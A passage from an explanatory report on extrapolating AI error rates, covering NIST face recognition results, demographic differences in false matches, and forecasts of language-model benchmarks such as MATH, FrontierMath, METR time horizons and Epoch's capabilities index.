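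NIST also introduced a new set of police photographs in 2018. When it ran the same programs on both sets, misses were roughly twice as common on the new set over most of the range of false-positive rates. Comparing 2013 results on the old set with 2018 results on the new one would therefore have understated the improvement by about one halving.

### Neural networks and more developers

In their 2018 report, Grother and colleagues attribute the fall since 2013 to deep convolutional neural networks, the type of program that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Developers either added these networks to their older methods or replaced those methods. The networks were much better at recognizing faces when the head was turned or the picture was poor. Some developers cut their misses by up to a factor of five between February and June 2018.

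The gains were also broad, since at least 28 developers had overtaken the best program of 2013. More developers were competing by then. Ten companies took part in 2002, and seven companies and three universities in 2010. The 2013 test had 16 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 30% more accurate now than in 2010*, and the researchers counted 45 in 2018. By March 2023 there were 93, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's page on NIST's results.

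The number of developers probably explains little of the faster fall. The error on visa photographs fell 67-fold between 2002 and 2010, with about ten participants in each of those years. That earlier fall also came before deep networks. In their report on the 2006 tests, Phillips and Scruggs credit better algorithms and cameras, a better understanding of lighting, and government challenge problems that gave researchers large sets of images to work on. So a change of method doesn't necessarily end a trend, but it is hard to predict from the error rates when the next useful method will arrive.

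### Results since 2018

The old verification series has no direct continuation. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a continuing test with more than 350 programs, but its default false match rate is 1 in 1,000,000, a thousand times stricter than the 1 in 1,000 used for the claim that errors halve every two years. Extending that claim from 0.3% in 2010 gives a false rejection rate of about 0.001% for 2026, or one in 85,000 genuine pairs. Current scores can't be used to check this forecast because they are measured at the stricter setting.

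The latest identification scores are just as easy to misread. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC, a Japanese company, at a fixed false-positive rate. This result comes from a different set of photographs than the 0.23% of 2018 and the 1.6%, so comparing it with either figure doesn't give a valid halving time. The first comparison would imply about ten years, and the second less than two.

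Comparing newer and older programs within each of NIST's current test sets is a better guide. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, compared the ten best programs less than three years old with the ten best older ones. Klare works for ROC, a company that sells face recognition, but took the scores from NIST's public tables. The halving times below are based on a three-year gap between the two groups, which is only approximate.

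| Photographs | Fall in error | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | Almost none | – |
| Border kiosk | 1.3-fold | 8 years |
| Visa and border | 1.5-fold | 5 years |
| Head turned more than 45 degrees | Over 3-fold | Under 2 years |

A halving every two years would have cut each error 2.8-fold. Only the error on side views fell by at least that much. Klare describes errors as falling exponentially from 2017 to 2022 and linearly since 2023, but doubts that this means progress has stalled. Errors in identifying people from mugshots were still falling, so the verification test may have become too easy. Klare suggests measuring verification accuracy at false match rates of 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million.

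Vendors' announcements are less useful to a forecaster because they mostly report rankings. Paravision (2025) says its newest program was among the top five in the world on visa and border photographs, in verification and identification. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the identification test in August 2026. A ranking compares a company with its rivals, so neither claim shows how fast the lowest error rate is falling.

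### What limits the error now

Mistakes in the identity labels also limit how low the measured error rate can fall in face recognition. In the 2018 test, the best program failed to place the right person among its first 50 candidates in 0.06% of searches of a 12-million-person gallery, and NIST judged such failures to be about as rare as clerical mistakes in the labels. When the gallery held only each person's latest photograph, the program failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches, or 0.27% after NIST's corrections. A correct match can also be counted as false when one person is on file under two identities.

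Ageing causes more of the remaining errors. NIST enrolled an early photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched for them with pictures taken up to 18 years later. The table shows how often three of the programs failed to rank the right person first.

| Program | 2 years later | 10 years later | 18 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.32% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Idemia | 1.10% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
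| Rank One | 2.12% | 7.1% | 15.4% |

Even for the best program, 18 years of ageing raised the error rate fivefold. Offsetting that would take more than two halvings. But better programs can reduce the problem, since Microsoft's error rate after 18 years was lower than Rank One's after two.

Poor photographs matter most when a system has to act without human review. With the 12-million-person gallery and false positives limited to 1 in 1,000, even the best program missed 10.7% of the people it should have found. It often ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to distinguish from a stranger's.

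Twins cause false matches. NIST enrolled one twin in the gallery and searched with a photo of the other. Five leading programs wrongly returned the enrolled twin in 99% to 100% of searches for identical twins, and usually confused same-sex fraternal twins as well. Klare thinks programs may never tell identical twins apart, and that other information, such as a note in the person's record, will be needed.

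In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who leads NIST's tests, listed very poor pictures, long-term ageing, children and injuries as the main remaining sources of error. Grother said that a search with a recent leading program will succeed every time if the person is in the gallery, the stored picture isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. Those conditions exclude many of the photographs for which a forecast of future errors would be most useful.

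### Conditions and groups behind the average

The two-year claim was explicitly about good frontal photographs, and error rates on other photographs could be much higher. In 2002, at a false match rate of 1 in 100, the best systems recognised 50% of faces photographed outdoors, compared with 90% indoors. A forecaster who used the indoor error rate for street cameras would have started with a fifth of the true rate.

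Error rates also differ between groups of people. In the 2002 test, men were easier to recognise than women, and older people were easier to recognise than younger ones. In the 2010 test, men were again easier to recognise in police photographs, but Grother, Quinn and Phillips warned that the way the pictures were taken might be the cause. For example, women are shorter on average, so a camera at a fixed height may photograph them from a worse angle.

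False match rates can vary even more, because an operator normally uses one threshold for everyone. Grother showed results for a program set to an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs from Eastern Europe but about 1 in 1,550 from West Africa. The session summary *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026) gives a range of about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 72 across groups.

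The false match rate can therefore differ between groups even when the threshold is set to give a fixed rate for the whole population. If the operator raises the threshold to protect the group with the most false matches, the program will also reject more genuine pairs. A forecast based on the published false non-match rate would then be too low for that system, even if the trend continued as predicted.

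## Fixed-rate extrapolation on newer AI benchmarks

The first ImageNet winner had an error rate of 28.2%, so it was usually right. Researchers now often build benchmarks on which the best systems fail almost every question, because systems soon score near the maximum on easier ones. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction.

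Halving an error rate of 95% in a year is a much bolder forecast than halving one of 6.66%, because it implies that systems which now fail nearly every question will answer about half of them correctly.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. Two tested vision, one with small photographs altered slightly to fool the program (adversarial CIFAR-10) and the other with short videos (Something-Something v2). Two tested language models, one with problems from mathematics competitions (MATH) and the other with multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level (MMLU).

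Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted what the best score on each benchmark would be at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table compares their forecasts for 2022 with the results. The misses are in log error, as in the ImageNet scorecard.

| Benchmark | Forecast score | Actual score | Miss | Forecast score was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.56 | Too low |
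| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.28 | Too low |
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 0.09 | Too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.12 | Too high |

The forecasters did fairly well on vision and badly on language. Both language results fell outside their 90% ranges, although Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions.

The halving rule would have done much better on MATH. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, an error rate of 93.1%. Halving that error gives a score of 53.5%, close to the actual result of 50.3%. That result came from Minerva, a language model that Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the no-change forecast would have been almost perfect.

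The rule also did reasonably well the following year. It gives 75.2% for MATH and 83.8% for MMLU in June 2023, and *AI forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports results of 69.6% and 86.4%. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU had been only 72.5% in July 2022. The error ratios for the three steps were 0.53, 0.61 and 0.42, which average close to a half. Three ratios are too few to establish a rate, especially as one of them depends on the exact deadline.

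Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023, and both results fell well inside his ranges. He ranked himself and the forecasting site Metaculus as the most accurate, and Hypermind as the least. He based his MATH forecast partly on a list of possible causes of improvement, such as better prompts for step-by-step reasoning and training on more mathematical text. He found it easy to imagine these causes adding 14 percentage points in total.

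By his count, the gain was 18 points. He guessed afterwards that 8 points came from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, 5 from a larger model and 4 from a better balance between model size and training data. He had overlooked that newer models would train on more data in general. He had also forgotten that a new record holder can be worse than the old one in some ways. The 2023 model was trained on much less mathematical text than Minerva, which he thought lowered its score by about a point.

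### S-shaped curves

A constant halving fails on hard benchmarks partly because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero for a while, climb steeply and then level off near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a simple formula. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. They write a model's score on a benchmark as

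score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope is steep when the questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one of them can then answer most of the others. It is shallow when the questions range from easy to very hard.

Under this formula, the odds of a correct answer (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) equal e^(α(*C* − *D*)). If capability rises by the same amount each year, the odds grow by the same factor each year, which gives a straight line on the log-odds scale. For ImageNet, that scale hardly differed from log error.

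The two scales differ a great deal on a benchmark where scores start near zero. The table below starts with a score of 2% and multiplies the odds by 4 every year.

| Year | Score | Error | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 98.0% | – |
| 1 | 7.5% | 92.5% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 24.6% | 75.4% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 56.6% | 43.4% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 16.1% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0.28 |

The underlying progress is steady over these five years, but the error ratio falls from 0.94 to 0.28 and would eventually settle at 0.25. The halving rule therefore predicts far too little error in the first two years and too much in the last two. Repeating the latest ratio is no safer. A forecaster who did that in year 2 would predict an error of 41% for year 5, about nine times the actual figure.

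A fixed error ratio is therefore a reasonable assumption only once systems get most of the questions right, as they already did in the 2010 ImageNet contest.

Ho and colleagues cite Owen (2024) as evidence that benchmark scores follow a rough S-curve, both over time and as training compute grows, and for the finding that language models' scores are especially hard to forecast before the steep part begins. The formula helps explain this difficulty, because scores of 0.5% and 2% are a full year of progress apart in the example above, but on a 50-question test they amount to no right answers or one.

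Real accuracy curves don't always run from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random scores 25%, so the error rate starts at 75%. An error floor can also keep the top of the curve below 100%.

### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

A survey of predictions for the end of 2025 allows a larger test of the halving rule. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the actual results with predictions from 421 people, most of them fairly new to working in AI. Four of the survey's benchmarks have scores that can be turned into error rates: SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems), Cybench (tasks from professional security competitions), OSWorld (simple computer tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems).

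| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Halving rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 85.9% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 67.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 62.3% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 62% | 40.7% |

The halving rule assumes the same rate of improvement on every benchmark, yet it did about as well as the median forecasts of 421 people who were following AI closely. Its average miss on the log scale was 0.41, compared with 0.40 for the median forecasts and 0.73 for the no-change forecast.

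The halving rule was close to the average error ratio across the four benchmarks, but it did not describe any of them well. The ratios were 0.67, 0.28, 0.36 and 0.78, with a mean of 0.52. The rule was too optimistic for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, where the error rate fell by less than half, and too pessimistic for the other two.

The starting score matters here too. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and some forecasters seem to have worked from the older scores. When the rule starts from those older scores, its average miss falls to 0.32.

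The older figures also show that comparing error ratios can be misleading. The error rate fell by 39% on FrontierMath, as accuracy rose from 2% to 40.7%, and by 58% on SWE-bench Verified, as accuracy rose from 55% to 80.9%. By that measure, SWE-bench Verified saw more progress, but the odds of a right answer rose 34-fold on FrontierMath and only 3.5-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

Epoch AI reviewed the reasons forecasters gave. On Cybench, many seem to have based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. They also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters expected scores to follow an S-curve. The score was already on the steep part, so they expected it to rise to about 90% and then level off.

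The error rate may have levelled off earlier because of flawed problems. Epoch AI doubted this, since earlier analyses had put their share at 5% to 10%. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so the error floor would be not far below the 19.1% error at the end of 2025. Models could still get below that floor, as with ImageNet's wrong labels, because the audit also found that they had seen some of the problems in training.

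The survey's fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, compares a system's work on machine-learning problems with that of human experts, whose performance is set as a score of 1. Scores have no fixed maximum of 100%. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, up from 0.61. Some people forecast scores above 1.82, the average across tasks of the estimated best possible result, much as a straight line through raw error rates eventually predicts a negative error.

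### FrontierMath Tier 4

The hardest FrontierMath problems form a separate group, Tier 4. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks, including Tier 4, were still well beyond existing models. They warned that the estimate probably exaggerated the difficulty, because almost every score on the newest benchmarks came from the flat bottom of the curve.

The best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026.

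| Date | Best score | Error | Halvings since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | 95% | – |
| May 2026 | 48% | 52% | 0.9 in ten months |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 4.4 in four months |

Halving the error every year from July 2025 worked quite well for ten months and then failed. It gives an error of 42% for September 2026, about 18 times the actual error. A rate fitted to the first ten months would have failed in the same way.

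The S-curve accounts for only part of the change. On the log-odds scale, the score rose by 0.29 a month up to May and by 0.95 a month after that, so progress still looks more than three times as fast in the later period.

Some of the remaining difference may come from changes to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The 48% score came from the old problems and the 97.6% score from the corrected ones. If some right answers were marked wrong because of errors in the old answer key, the old score was too low and the improvement was smaller than it looks.

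This test can't measure another halving, because an error rate of 2.4% on 43 problems is about one missed problem, and a system can't miss half a problem. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

### METR's time horizon

A forecaster can avoid the flat ends of the S-curve by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete instead of how many it gets right on a fixed list. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, does this with its time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert. For each model, they then fit an S-shaped curve to its chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

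The curve is steepest at its midpoint, where the data are most informative. As models improve, the midpoint moves to longer tasks, and its definition sets no upper limit. The forecaster extrapolates a doubling horizon instead of a halving error rate.

The doubling time depends heavily on the years and tasks included. METR's 2025 paper estimated it at 207 days, about seven months. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the figures since 2024, and a short forum post, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, gives the figures since 2023.

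| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is 207 days in the 2025 paper and 89 days in the 2026 table mostly because the second figure counts only recent years, so the two figures alone don't show that progress became more than twice as fast. Part of the difference also comes from the new tasks, which shortened the doubling time for the period since 2024 by 18%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so produce a slightly different trend.

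The forecast depends heavily on which doubling time is used. A horizon that doubles every 207 days grows 3.4-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

METR's January table gives a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Doubling every 207 days from there predicts about 6.6 hours six months later, while doubling every 89 days predicts nearly 15. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In this rough comparison the faster rate was closer, though METR corrected its model in March 2026, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, so the two horizons may not be fully comparable.

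*METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on the January figures, points out that METR's original hint of a faster trend was based on only six models. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. Companies can raise that share quickly only while it is small, much as ImageNet teams could switch to graphics processors only once.

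The horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the available tasks limit how long a horizon can be measured. Even the enlarged set has only 31 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the published result may not show whether a forecast of 30 hours for the next model was right.

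The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in them could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is plausible. On an exponential trend, a 30% reduction is only about half a doubling, or some six weeks of progress at the 89-day rate. But the noise most affects models near the edge of the task set, so it can also make the recent trend look steeper than it is.

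The differences between kinds of task are a bigger problem for anyone interested in vision. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. If the visual horizon also doubled every 207 days, it would need 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or three to four years, to reach today's software horizon. METR's headline trend gives no reason to expect the visual horizon to grow at that rate.

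### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the ceiling by combining many benchmarks. It uses the S-curve formula from Ho and colleagues, who fitted it to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model had results on at least four benchmarks. Because of this overlap, models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with them.

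The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The model received no dates, but the best capability still rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

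This rate can be converted to error ratios. On a benchmark with slope α, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of e^(0.55α) a year, and once the error is small, the error shrinks by the same factor. A yearly halving requires a slope of about 1.26, and the fourfold growth in the earlier example requires about 2.5. If the formula is right, models can improve at one steady rate while the error halves every year on one benchmark and every six months on another, only because the questions on one vary more in difficulty.

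For their own forecast, Ho and colleagues extended the straight line to about 4.4 units by October 2028. To make that number easier to interpret, they related capability to METR's time horizon. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

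The forecast converts to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion formula gives a figure of that size only if a week has 168 hours, so 17 weeks is well over a year of ordinary working time.

They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. To see how such a forecast could fail, they extended the line from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line was slightly too low for the following year. They had picked this date as the worst case, so the small miss is mildly encouraging.

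They also looked for a change in the trend and found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. But on artificial data with no acceleration, the same method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The break alone is weak evidence of acceleration, although METR's figures also suggest faster progress from about 2024.

Later results favour the faster rate. The published index stretches the paper's scale, so the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 becomes 24.2 points (from 125.8 to 150), and one unit equals about 23 points. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score in August 2025 at the naive rate of 0.55 units a year gives 164 points for September 2026, while the faster rate gives 167. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists that model at 167.

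A model's skills can't all be captured in a single number, though. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, than expected from their overall capability, and several Claude models did worse. Some Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarks in the index also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a forecast of the index is less useful for predicting how well models will interpret images.

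### Expert forecasts compared with simple rules

Experts have mostly underestimated progress on language and mathematics benchmarks. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast progress on several of them. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of earlier predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group gave to the actual results.

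| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four outcomes are related, so they don't count as four independent failures. A single underestimate of how fast language models would improve could have caused all of them.

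The 38 settled questions also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons. Across all of them, individual forecasters did not beat the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the simple rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The result is therefore a poor guide to benchmarks, which change fast.

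Experts in a more recent survey also forecast too little progress. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, a level the median expert had expected to take five years.

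The miss is less certain than those figures suggest. The benchmark's problems change regularly, and the institute notes that scores may be lower on later sets, although the 33% will still count for the survey question. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2 solved five, the four leading models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With 15 problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 percentage points, so a model with the same ability could easily have scored 20% on another set.
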